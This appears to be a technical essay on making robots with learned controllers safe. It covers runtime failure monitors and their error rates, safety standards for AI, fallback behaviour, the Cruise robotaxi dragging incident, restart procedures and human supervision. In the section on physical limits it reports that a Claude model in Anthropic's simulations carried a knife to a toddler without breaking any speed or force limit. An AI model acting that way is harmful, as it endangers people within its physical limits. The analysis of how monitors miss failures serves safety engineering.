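A monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a common method to set one. For each task, the threshold is the highest warning score from 19 recorded successful runs. If a new successful run is statistically like those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

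According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), the monitor's guarantee on false alarms does not strictly hold when hardware wears, sensors drift, or operators and surroundings change. It also gives no bound on how many failures the monitor will miss, because researchers set the threshold from successful runs alone.

Tests on real robots show that monitors can have high rates of both false alarms and missed failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared several monitors, and one, RND-OE, raised a false alarm in about 60 percent of the real robot's successful runs. The paper's speed ranking included only monitors that caught at least 40 percent of failures and raised no alarm in at least 40 percent of successful runs, so a monitor could qualify while missing up to 60 percent of failures.

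*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports better results with Sentinel, which combines a consistency check with a vision-language model that analyzes video of the task. In a box-closing test with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, Sentinel detected every failure and raised false alarms in 13 percent of successful runs. At that rate, an arm handling one casting a minute would be interrupted needlessly about eight times an hour. The experiments used language models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

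Such tests use small samples. The surgical study evaluated its monitors on 10 failed runs for each type of failure and 20 successful runs for each task on the real robot. At 95 percent confidence, a monitor that caught all 10 failures could still miss up to 26 percent of failures of that type, and one that raised no false alarms in 20 successful runs could still raise them in up to 14 percent of such runs.

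An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better outcome than there would have been without it, so its timing matters as well. The surgical study counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any time after the failure begins, which may be too late to prevent harm. In *ActProbe* (2026), a real Unitree G1-D humanoid picked up a pear and a milk carton, but the researchers ran the monitor on the recordings afterwards, so no alarm interrupted the robot. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes to evaluate each monitor together with the intervention its alarm triggers.

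All these tests, like the success rates from the car plants, count failed tasks rather than dangerous movements. A monitor may also fail to flag a grey glove as unfamiliar if it looks enough like a casting. These monitors can add useful stops, but the evidence doesn't support relying on one to protect a person.

### The trusted layer needs trusted sensing

A speed limit needs only the sensors in the joints or wheels, but a limit on the distance to a person also needs something that detects the person. Under ASTM's standard, the recovery function may use only data that the input manager has checked. These checks can catch a frozen sensor or an impossible value, but they help little if the camera image is perfect and the software fails to recognise the worker in it.

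A safety-rated laser scanner avoids this problem because it reacts to any object in its zone. But it cannot distinguish a leg from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. A scanner near the floor may also miss someone leaning in from above. Software that recognises people in camera images could fill these gaps, but the best such software uses machine learning. The trusted layer would then depend on a neural network whose reliability is as hard to establish as the controller's. If both use the same camera or similar training data, both could fail on the same scene.

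A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can go wrong when a safety response depends on classification. A car running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit a woman walking her bicycle across the road. According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), the system had sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting in the five seconds before the collision. Volvo had built automatic braking into the car, but it was off in favour of Uber's own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact.

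A trusted layer should therefore brake for any solid object in the robot's path, however the software classifies it. Classification can help the robot plan a better route, but a change of label should not delay braking. This rule suits a robot that drives through open space but not one that has to touch things, because an arm that stops for every object near its gripper can never pick up a casting.

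### Physical limits do not capture meaning

A robot could carry a kitchen knife to a toddler at walking pace, stop at the required distance and hold out the handle without breaking any limit on speed, force or space. A Claude model did this in Anthropic's simulations, and a filter that only prevented collisions would not have stopped it.

A designer could write a barrier function for this case, such as the distance between any blade and any child minus two metres, and the mathematics would work as before. But the filter would have to recognise blades and children, which again requires learned software. It would also need separate rules for the power bank in the pot of water, the bleach next to the acid and every other case in which individually harmless movements combine to cause harm.

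Limiting what the robot can reach or do is more dependable. A family can lock the knives away, and a manufacturer can restrict a household robot to tasks such as folding laundry. A learned check that rejects suspicious instructions is worth adding, but it leaves some risk that no physical limit will catch. Factories have an advantage because they can control which objects and people come near the robot.

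### When two limits conflict

Limits that are each sensible on their own can together leave the robot no permitted movement. Suppose the wheeled robot uses the filter described above, and a worker walks toward it at 1.6 metres per second from 0.6 metres away. The condition requires the robot to retreat at 1 metre per second or more. But a colleague is standing 0.5 metres behind it, and the same condition limits its speed toward the colleague to 0.4 metres per second. No speed satisfies both limits, so the optimization problem has no solution.

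Balancing robots face a similar conflict. If someone pushes a humanoid, it may need to take a long, quick step to avoid falling. A limit on leg speed, meant to protect people's shins, could prevent that step and cause the robot to fall on someone.

When several monitors might recommend different responses, ASTM requires an "arbitrator" to select one recovery function, for example the one with the least risky outcome. Designers of safety filters can similarly rank the limits and, when two conflict, allow the filter to break the less important one by as little as possible. With the two workers, the robot should probably stand still, because the walking worker can step aside, while the colleague may not notice the robot backing up.

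Such rankings determine which limit the robot may break, but someone may still get hurt. The designer therefore also has to search for states in which the limits conflict and keep the robot out of them. For the wheeled robot, that might mean banning it from aisles where people can approach from both sides.

### Whether learned software may perform a safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a learned person detector should itself count as a safety function. If it could, much of the difficulty with sensing would disappear. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, which remains current. It contains no requirements, so nobody can formally comply with it. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).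 According to the text, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much influence they have on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system | A network that detects a person and triggers the only stop |
| B | Used only to develop such a system | A tool that helps engineers write safety software |
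| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network that triggers extra stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A learned controller that designers have fully separated |

The report also divides the technology into classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can meet them in part, with additional methods to cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough, which rules it out for levels A to C. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class.

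A learned controller inside trusted limits seems to fit level D, but it can also match the report's example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. A robot arm that runs into its speed limit every few minutes under learned control does this, however well the designer separates its computer from the safety controller. Its maker would have to show that the safety functions can handle the extra demand.

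ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 sets requirements and is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 covers guidance, according to its proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026. The specification was still a draft at the end of June, according to a webinar by the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026). All three parts cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around an AI system, so the committee has not ruled out the first option.

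The best argument for allowing learned detectors is that some hazards have no conventional detector. A laser scanner cannot find a hand among castings or tell a child from a box, so a ban may leave people unprotected from those hazards. Detecting a person is also a much narrower task than controlling a robot. Each test image has a right answer, and engineers can collect millions of such images.

*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) is a mailing-list post by Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Kindermann suggests that an engineer who uses AI for safety today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that an engineer might one day have to explain why they left out AI that would have prevented an accident. The car industry already has a published specification for AI in vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and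 artificial intelligence* (2024). In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the specification's technical content is useful in other industries.

Opponents respond that nobody can show that a learned detector is reliable enough. Ladkin points out that the methods in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, do not work for "black box" software, whose internal operation engineers cannot analyse. The alternative is statistical testing, which is controversial for safety software. As with the stop signal, it would also take a very long time. Showing that a detector meets the minimum for PL d would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) rejects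 relying on AI for safety in warehouses altogether.

Ladkin also criticises TR 5469 for describing AI as a model that an algorithm uses, for example to make a prediction, whereas an adaptive controller issues commands and receives feedback through the machine's movements. A VLA also issues commands, so the objection matters more for robots that learn to move than for a person detector, which does little more than check an image for people.

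Learned detectors are easiest to justify when they can only trigger extra stops, because a person the detector misses is no worse off than with the laser scanner alone. Manufacturers, however, have a commercial reason to want the software to override the scanner when it recognises that the object in the scanner's zone is a pallet, so that the robot can continue at full speed. This use needs much stronger evidence, because a wrong answer removes protection that the worker would otherwise have had. Manufacturers could gather some of that evidence by running the detector alongside a scanner that keeps control of the stop, and recording every disagreement. A thousand robots running day and night would accumulate three million hours in about four months. The record would also need enough encounters with people in different clothes, postures and lighting, because hours in empty aisles show little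 about how reliably the detector recognises people.

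## Fallback behaviour and restarting after a stop

When a runtime monitor disconnects the learned controller, the robot may be holding a heavy load, leaning over a worker or standing in a doorway. Engineers therefore prepare a fallback behaviour, a simple routine that takes over and brings the robot to a minimum-risk condition. This is a stable state in which the robot can wait until a person deals with the problem.

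### A ladder of responses

A robot can respond to trouble by slowing down, pausing, retreating, putting down its load, moving to its minimum-risk condition or cutting its power. The milder responses interrupt the work less but depend on more of the robot still working. Cutting the power requires almost nothing to be working, which is why conventional machines go straight to it.

Suppose a kitchen robot, an arm on a heavy wheeled base, is carrying a pan of hot oil from the hob to a counter at half a metre per second when a cook steps up beside it. The obvious response is to stop as fast as possible, but braking tilts the surface of the oil:

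rise at the front edge = *r* × *a*/*g*

Here *r* is the radius of the pan, *a* is the deceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the radius is 12 centimetres, braking at 2 metres per second squared raises the oil at the front edge by 2.4 centimetres, and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared raises it by only 0.6 centimetres, but the pan then travels 25 centimetres before it stops, instead of 6. The gentle stop is better if the cook is clear of the pan's path. If the cook's arm is 10 centimetres in front of the pan, the robot will either hit the arm or splash it, so it has to slow down before anyone comes that close.

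| Response | What happens to the pan | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | It continues to the counter at lower speed | Everything, including the learned controller |
| Pause | The arm holds it level and still | Motors and joint sensors |
| Retreat | The arm moves it back the way it came | Motors, joint sensors, a stored path and a check that the path is clear |
| Put down the load | The arm sets it on the ring it came from | The same parts, plus a way to detect that the pan is resting on the ring |
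| Minimum-risk condition | It stays on the ring while the empty arm folds over the base | Motors and joint sensors |
| Cut power | It stays where it is, in the gripper or on the ring | Brakes and a gripper that hold without power |

Pausing is only a temporary measure when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil beside a cook. The cook may bump into the pan, and the robot's motors may overheat if they hold it for long. If the robot instead puts the pan back on the ring and folds its arm, it can wait for an hour. Someone still has to turn off the hob, unless the designer has made that part of the robot's fallback behaviour.

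### Each response must work without the part that failed

A fallback behaviour can't be relied on if it depends on the part whose failure triggered it. For example, if a kitchen robot's learned controller mistakes the cook's sleeve for a cloth while moving a pan, that controller can't be trusted to find a clear place to put the pan down. The fallback can instead retrace the stored path to the cooker ring, using the joint sensors to track position and a separate scanner to check for people.

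If a joint sensor sticks, the robot's software no longer has a reliable position for the pan. The arm should lock its brakes where it is and sound an alarm, because retreating could tip the pan. If the main computer crashes, a separate safety controller must run the fallback from its own short program. In a power failure, the robot can rely only on its brakes and gripper, so a spring should close the gripper, and opening it should require power.

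The designer can check this by taking each part in turn and crossing out every response that needs it. In the table, losing the joint sensors removes every response between slowing down and cutting the power. Slowing down doesn't help either if the controller is working from a false position, which leaves cutting the power as the only usable response of the six on the ladder.

Each response also needs a time limit, enforced by a timer that the fallback software cannot reset. If the pan isn't on the ring after five seconds, the brakes lock. Without the timer, a robot could spend minutes trying to put the pan on a ring that somebody has covered with a chopping board.

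The best order depends on the situation. If the arm is pressing the hot pan against the cook, pausing prolongs the burn and locking the brakes makes it worse. The robot has to move the pan away, and the safest direction is usually back along the last few centimetres of its path, because that space was free a moment ago.

### Whether the robot can still complete its fallback

Unlike the kitchen robot, a humanoid cannot always lock its brakes without falling over. Its safe posture requires working motors and balance software, so its fallback behaviour may fail, depending on what the robot is doing when the fallback begins.

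*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, a study from March 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, turns this into a number. The stoppability value of a state is the probability that the robot, if the fallback begins in that state, reaches its end posture within a time limit without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit on the way:

*V*(*x*) = Pr[ for some *T* ≤ *T*max, *x*(*T*) ∈ *E* and *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, given *x*(0) = *x* ]

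- *x* is the state in which the fallback begins, including the robot's posture and speed.
- *x*(*t*) is the state *t* seconds later.
- *T*max is the time limit.
- *S* is the set of safe states.
- *E* is the set of acceptable end postures, all of which are also in *S*.

If 93 of 100 stops from the same state would end well, *V* is 0.93. The designer chooses a threshold α and treats a state as stoppable if *V* is at least α. *V* depends on the fallback behaviour, so a better fallback makes more states stoppable.

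In the study, the robot ends upright, with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set position. The researchers call this a minimum-risk condition, but the robot needs power to hold it. The value therefore gives the chance that the robot reaches this posture, but doesn't show how long it could stay standing with a fault.

### How the monitor learned to recognise unsafe states

Nobody can compute *V* exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it. The robot, a Unitree G1, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and released it. The researchers recorded its movements, loaded individual moments into a simulator and triggered the fallback from each one. They labelled a stop "safe" if the robot ended upright without a collision, and "unsafe" otherwise.

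The team used an augmented-reality headset to overlay a virtual workplace on an open space, so that the real robot could move while collisions happened only in simulation.

Most moments in a normal run are easy cases, such as steady walking, and add little to training. The PRISM method began with three recorded runs and added three more in each round. After each round, it found the regions where the network made its largest errors, then sampled new runs densely there and sparsely elsewhere.

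| Test | Sampling method | Recorded runs | Samples | Unsafe states caught | Safe states passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation | Uniform, similar number of samples | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Uniform, same number of runs | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot | Uniform, similar number of samples | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
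| Real robot | Uniform, same number of runs | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

PRISM caught almost ten percentage points more unsafe states in simulation than uniform sampling with about as many samples. Part of that gain probably came from more varied samples, because PRISM's were spread over 54 runs instead of 30. With the same 54 runs, uniform sampling did slightly better than PRISM but needed 71 percent more samples. PRISM's score changed little for most of the training, then rose by more than ten points between rounds 13 and 17, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

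The researchers report that the unsafe states were typically collisions rather than falls, with the lower body standing still while the upper body hit something during the stop. The fallback moved the arms to their set position without any information about the surroundings, so it was most dangerous while the robot was reaching over the conveyor to pick up or put down the object. A fallback that first withdrew the hands along the path they had taken might have avoided many of these collisions, which would improve safety more than predicting them better.

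The real-robot test used five new runs. The states came from the physical robot, but the labels appear to come from simulated stops, as in training. The result therefore shows that the network works on real sensor readings, but provides less evidence about whether real stops would end as the simulator predicts.

Friction is one reason to doubt that they would. When the team raised the floor's friction beyond the usual range in simulation, the monitor caught only 74.7 percent of unsafe states, down from 88.8 percent under the default settings. On a high-friction floor, the feet cannot slide slightly during a hard stop, so the robot tips over their edges. Unsafe states also became more common. Together, these changes raised the share of all states that were unsafe and missed from 3.4 to 9.3 percent. A new rubber mat in front of a workbench might have a similar effect.

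### What false alarms cost

On the real robot, the monitor wrongly flagged 30 percent of safe states as unsafe. If the monitor checked several times a second and every flag triggered a stop, the robot would hardly ever finish a task. The study calls the monitor's caution "highly desirable" because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

That is true of a single alarm, but needless stops also create danger. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a demonstration with a manufacturing robot in which the most dangerous situations arose during and after emergency states. Overly cautious safety rules caused most of those emergency states, in response to harmless entries into the shared workspace. A person who sees a robot stop for no reason may walk up to it, reach in or restart it in a hurry.

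It is also unclear what the robot should do when the monitor finds an unsafe state, because the fallback will, by definition, probably fail from there. Triggering it immediately can cause the predicted collision. A high threshold helps if *V* falls gradually, because the stop then begins while it is still likely to succeed. But the researchers found that outcomes in their task were nearly deterministic, which suggests that *V* drops abruptly from close to one to close to zero.

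The study suggests a layered fallback for such cases, in which a recovery routine first returns the robot to a state where it can stop safely and then starts the stop. A robot reaching over a conveyor, for example, might first withdraw its hands. A monitor that delays a non-urgent stop by half a second, until the arms are clear, may be more useful than one that triggers extra stops.

### Does 99 percent accuracy meet SIL 2?

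The study's results for different thresholds show a trend opposite to what its definition implies. A state counts as stoppable if its score is at least the threshold α, so raising α should make the monitor more cautious. In the results table, however, the monitor catches 99.38 percent of unsafe states at a threshold of 0.47 but only 81.52 percent at 0.57.

The likely explanation is that the trained network scores danger rather than stoppability. One of the study's graphs is consistent with this, because its high values mean "unsafe". An engineer who relied on the written definition and raised α to be careful would make the robot less safe. In the table, more than a third of the safe states also lie between the two thresholds. For a task with nearly deterministic outcomes, true probabilities would be close to zero or one, so the score is hard to read as a probability.

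*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* concludes from the 99 percent figure that the monitor meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. This probably refers to the IEC 61508 scale for safety functions that have to act at most once a year, such as a valve that shuts down a chemical plant. On that scale, SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands. A robot that picks things up all day needs its monitor far more often, so the scale for machinery applies, where SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

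Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state only once an hour and the monitor misses 0.62 percent of these states, as it did at the most cautious threshold. The monitor would then miss one about every 161 hours, roughly 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit. The real figure could be better or worse. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the monitor may catch a danger a few frames late or miss a whole series of frames together. Accuracy per state does not show which of these happens.

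A SIL also applies to the complete safety function, which here includes the cameras that locate the robot, the computer that runs the network, the fallback software and the motors. A failure in any of them can prevent the stop. The standards also require a controlled development process, which a test score can't replace. The monitor may still be a useful addition, but the evidence doesn't support giving it any SIL.

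### Cruise and a fallback that made an injury worse

The term "minimum-risk condition" comes from automated driving, where it is usually written "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the industry's guide to driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the condition need not have the lowest possible risk.

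Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had five levels of fallback response, based on how well the car could still drive. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. With a more serious fault, it returned to the depot, pulled over, or slowed down while steering out of the way. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. A separate routine chose the car's response after a collision.

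On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct what followed and filed Exponent's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

| Time after the car hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Impact at about 30 km/h, which the software classifies as a side collision |
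| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 6 metres further on |

The software pulled the car over because it had wrongly located the pedestrian at the car's side. After a frontal collision, it would have kept the car where it was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it used to locate her had only her raised leg in view. The car didn't need to move because it was already in the outermost lane, but an error in the software's map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even though the software had misjudged the pedestrian's position.

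Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback did what its designers intended for a side collision. But it relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, and a fallback ladder is supposed to avoid that dependence. A camera on the left side showed her legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

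A check on the car's wheels finally stopped it. The check still worked because it did not depend on recognising people. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for remote help is justified. However, a car that waits in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance, and the city had criticised Cruise for such obstructions. After a collision, avoiding the risk of dragging someone still matters more than a delay of a few seconds while a remote assistant connects.

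### What changed after the collision

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after a dispute over what the company had disclosed. A few days later Cruise paused driverless operation everywhere. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and developed a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

In January 2024 Cruise offered to settle with the Public Utilities Commission by paying $75,000 and reporting more about collisions and minimal risk conditions. Such reports are useful because a fallback that ends without injury may still reveal a weakness. If Cruise had examined every earlier case where a car moved after a collision, it might have found the problem sooner.

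Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Robots in factories and homes should have a separate fallback for contact with a person. Folding the arms or driving to the charger is sensible when there has been no contact. After unexpected contact, the robot should reduce the force it exerts, move only as far as that requires, and wait for a person.

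### Safe again, able to continue, allowed to continue

After a robot stops, safe-state recovery, task recovery and resumption are separate steps. In the kitchen, safe-state recovery is complete when the pan is on the ring and the arm is folded. Task recovery means the robot can continue its job, which requires it to locate the pan, check how much oil is left and grip the handle again. Even then, it may not be safe to restart. Resumption is the restart itself, and it requires someone's permission.

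Any of these can happen without the others. If the pan is upside down on the floor, the robot may be safe but have nothing left to carry. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. It then needs a new plan, a safe end to the task or human help. Conversely, the pan may be ready to lift while the cook is kneeling in front of the hob to wipe up oil.

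The Cruise car's software treated its first stop as a step in a manoeuvre, so nothing required a check before the next movement.

### Resetting the robot

ISO 13849-1 requires a manual reset wherever the risk assessment calls for one. A person has to operate a separate device deliberately, and the reset may take effect only if all the safeguards are working. Like releasing an emergency stop, resetting only permits a start, and a separate command is needed to start the machine. The reset device has to be outside the danger zone, where the person can see that nobody is inside the zone.

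A fixed reset button outside the danger zone works well for an arm behind a fence, because the fence marks the zone. A walking robot's danger zone moves with it, so a reset button on its chest would always be inside the zone. A portable device can solve this if it works only from a suitable distance and the person using it has a clear view of the robot. If the robot has stopped between two shelves, someone has to walk around it before resetting it.

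Some robots can safely restart on their own. For example, a delivery robot that pauses for a passer-by can continue when the path is clear; otherwise it would need an attendant all day. But if a monitor stopped the robot because its learned controller behaved strangely, a clear path doesn't mean the problem has gone, because the controller will probably produce the same movement from the same image. The person who resets the robot needs to know why it stopped, so the robot should display the reason.

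### Freeing a trapped person

Anyone trapped by the robot should be freed before it is reset. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, its locked brakes hold the person there. ISO 10218 requires a means of moving the arm without power, which rescuers can use, but releasing a brake can let the arm drop under its own weight. Rescuers should support the arm first, then release the brakes one joint at a time if the design allows.

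The first people to arrive may never have seen the robot, so they need release points marked on its body and an instruction they can follow in seconds. A humanoid should also have visible places to grip. If it falls on someone, two people have to lift it off without getting their fingers caught in its joints, and humanoids weigh 66 kilograms on average.

Rescuers also need to be certain that the robot will not move. In San Francisco, the emergency crew had to ask Cruise's remote assistants, through the car, to keep it in place while the crew freed the pedestrian. A robot should have a switch or plug that anyone on the scene can use to disconnect the motors, and that no remote command can override. If a balancing robot is still standing, the crew has to support or lower it before disconnecting the motors.

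### Discarding old movements and checking the load

A learned controller often outputs a short series of movements at once, so a stop can leave the rest in memory. Suppose the kitchen robot receives one second of movement at a time and stops after 0.2 seconds. If it later finishes the series at half a metre per second, it moves the pan 40 centimetres based on an image from before the stop, and the cook's hand may now be in that space.

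The restart should delete all pending movements and begin with a new image. It should also set each joint's target position to its present position. Otherwise, if rescuers pushed the arm aside while the power was off, the motor controllers may still hold the old targets, and the arm would snap back to them when the power returns.

Old information can also remain outside the robot. One example involves Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates robots with lifts and doors. In the bug report *Robot enters lift without session when its ongoing task was cancelled*, cwrx777 describes a robot that was waiting for a lift when the user cancelled its task and assigned a new one. The robot then entered the lift without a valid reservation. This is a single user's report, but it illustrates why a restart has to renew reservations and permissions as well as movements.

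The load needs its own check before the robot resumes its task. The weight measured at the wrist shows whether the pan is still in the gripper and roughly how much oil it contains, but not whether the handle has slipped or the oil is hot enough to ignite. To test its grip, the robot can lift the pan a centimetre, hold it for a second and put it down if the weight shifts. If oil is missing, it is probably on the floor, where it can make the cook slip and lengthen the robot's braking distance.

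### When one failure should stop every robot

An error in a learned controller is present in every robot that runs the same network, whereas a worn brake affects only one robot. If one arm closes its gripper on a grey glove, a thousand others may do the same when a glove like it appears in front of them.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night causes its first serious injury after one million total hours. The investigation takes a week, and the fleet would run another 168,000 hours in that time if it were not stopped. If the true rate is one such injury per million hours, the chance of at least one more that week is about 15 percent. But a single injury is also consistent with a much higher rate. At the 95 percent upper confidence limit, about 4.7 injuries per million hours, the chance is 55 percent.

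After the collision, Cruise kept its fleet on the road with the same collision routine for three weeks, until the state intervened. According to Koopman, the chief executive called the collision an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. The cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record was evidence about ordinary driving, but it provided little evidence of what the software would do with a person under the car. Koopman recommends suspending operations after any major event.

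How many robots have to stop depends on what the investigation has established:

| Finding | Robots that should stop |
|---|---|
| Serious injury, cause unknown | All robots with the same learned controller |
| The controller misread a particular kind of scene | Robots that could meet such a scene |
| A map or setting was wrong at one site | Robots at that site |
| A part wore out | That robot, and others with parts of similar age or from the same batch |

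A company can begin with the widest halt and narrow it as it learns more. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, recently halted part of its service. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled the cars for a software update, but kept the fleet running on local roads.

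The halt itself must be safe. If a thousand robots stop wherever they are, some will be blocking fire exits or holding hot pans. Unless the danger is immediate, each robot should finish or reverse its current step and then park. An attacker could also misuse a command that halts everything, so the robots have to verify who sent it. Restarting should need more approval than halting, because a needless halt usually only causes a delay.

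The repair is often a retrained network, which may make new mistakes in scenes that the old one handled well. Gao and colleagues distinguish between validating new parameters, releasing them and activating them on a robot. Keeping these steps separate lets a company restart a few robots under close watch before it restarts the rest.

### Withdrawing permission at random moments

A robot may have to stop even though nothing has failed and nobody is in danger, for example because the kitchen is closing or a manager has cancelled the order. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, treats this withdrawal of permission separately and notes that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. A robot that has started pouring oil cannot undo it the way software can reverse a half-finished payment.

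The proposal is to approve an exit for each stage of the task in advance, then withdraw permission at random moments and compare what the robot does with the approved plan. For the pan, the plan might look like this:

| Stage when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Gripper is approaching the pan | Withdraw the empty gripper |
| Pan is just above the ring | Set it back down |
| Pan is between hob and counter | Put it on the nearer free surface |
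| Robot is pouring oil | Tilt the pan upright, then put it down |
| Pan is on the counter, gripper still closed | Open the gripper and withdraw |

Some industries already define such exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML and ISA-88, which describe the operating states of packaging machines and batch processes, but advises companies to check that these cover every stage. Companies should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit.

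Random timing helps because engineers otherwise tend to test stops at convenient moments, such as between two steps. Random tests can still miss a short dangerous phase. If the robot pours for 2 seconds of a 40-second task, 59 random withdrawals give a 95 percent chance of hitting the pouring at least once. For a critical phase of 0.2 seconds, such as the moment when the pan leaves the ring, the same chance requires 598 withdrawals. Most of these trials can run in simulation or with cold water. Engineers can add extra trials around the moments when the load moves from one hand or surface to another, much as PRISM sampled most densely where its monitor made mistakes.

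Passing the test shows only that the robot follows its exit plan, so the plan needs to be checked separately. For example, the Cruise car would have passed a test of whether it pulls over after a side collision.

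## Supervision by people

A fallback behaviour often ends with the robot waiting for a person. Many companies also expect people to notice problems that the robot's own monitors miss and to step in before anyone gets hurt. People can do this only if the robot's first odd movement comes early enough for them to react before it causes harm.

A worker standing beside a robot may need about one second to press a stop button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that drivers of automated cars take 2.72 seconds on average to take over after an alert. In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), people watching several simulated self-driving cars at once took 13 seconds on average to respond to a possible problem. A robot walking at 1 metre per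 second covers 1, 2.7 and 13 metres in those times, before it begins to stop.

Supervision works best against dangers that develop slowly. A supervisor cannot prevent a fast arm from hitting someone half a metre away, but if a kitchen robot has left a pan of oil on a lit hob, the supervisor may have several minutes to notice and turn off the heat.

### Four forms of supervision

In direct control, a person steers the robot, for example with a joystick. When single actions need approval, the robot proposes a step and waits for a person to accept it. A person can also watch the robot work and stop it when something looks wrong. With remote help on request, the robot works alone and calls someone when it gets stuck.

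| Form | Time the person has | What they need to see | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A fraction of a second per correction | A live view with little delay | How to steer this robot |
| Approval of single actions | As long as the robot can wait | The proposed action and whom it could affect | What the action could lead to |
| Watching with power to stop | Less than the time until harm | The robot and everyone near it, all the time | What normal behaviour looks like |
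| Remote help on request | As long as the robot can wait | The scene, and what happened before the call | Why the robot stopped |

Approval gives people time to think, but it is slow. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a pilot in which people gave robots 14 instructions and approved a list of steps for each before anything moved. Reaching the action took 198 seconds on average, compared with about 300 for planning by hand. That delay is acceptable for a batch of work, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model computes new movements several times a second. A person can approve "put the casting in the fixture" but not every path the gripper takes, and the path determines whether it hits a worker.

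Remote help takes up far less of a person's time. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a single learning robot tested on four tasks needed 21 to 45 seconds of help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. At that rate, ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time on average. If the robots get stuck independently of each other, though, roughly 7 to 25 percent of their calls for help would come while the operator is busy with another robot. Each robot therefore needs a minimum-risk condition in which it can wait safely.

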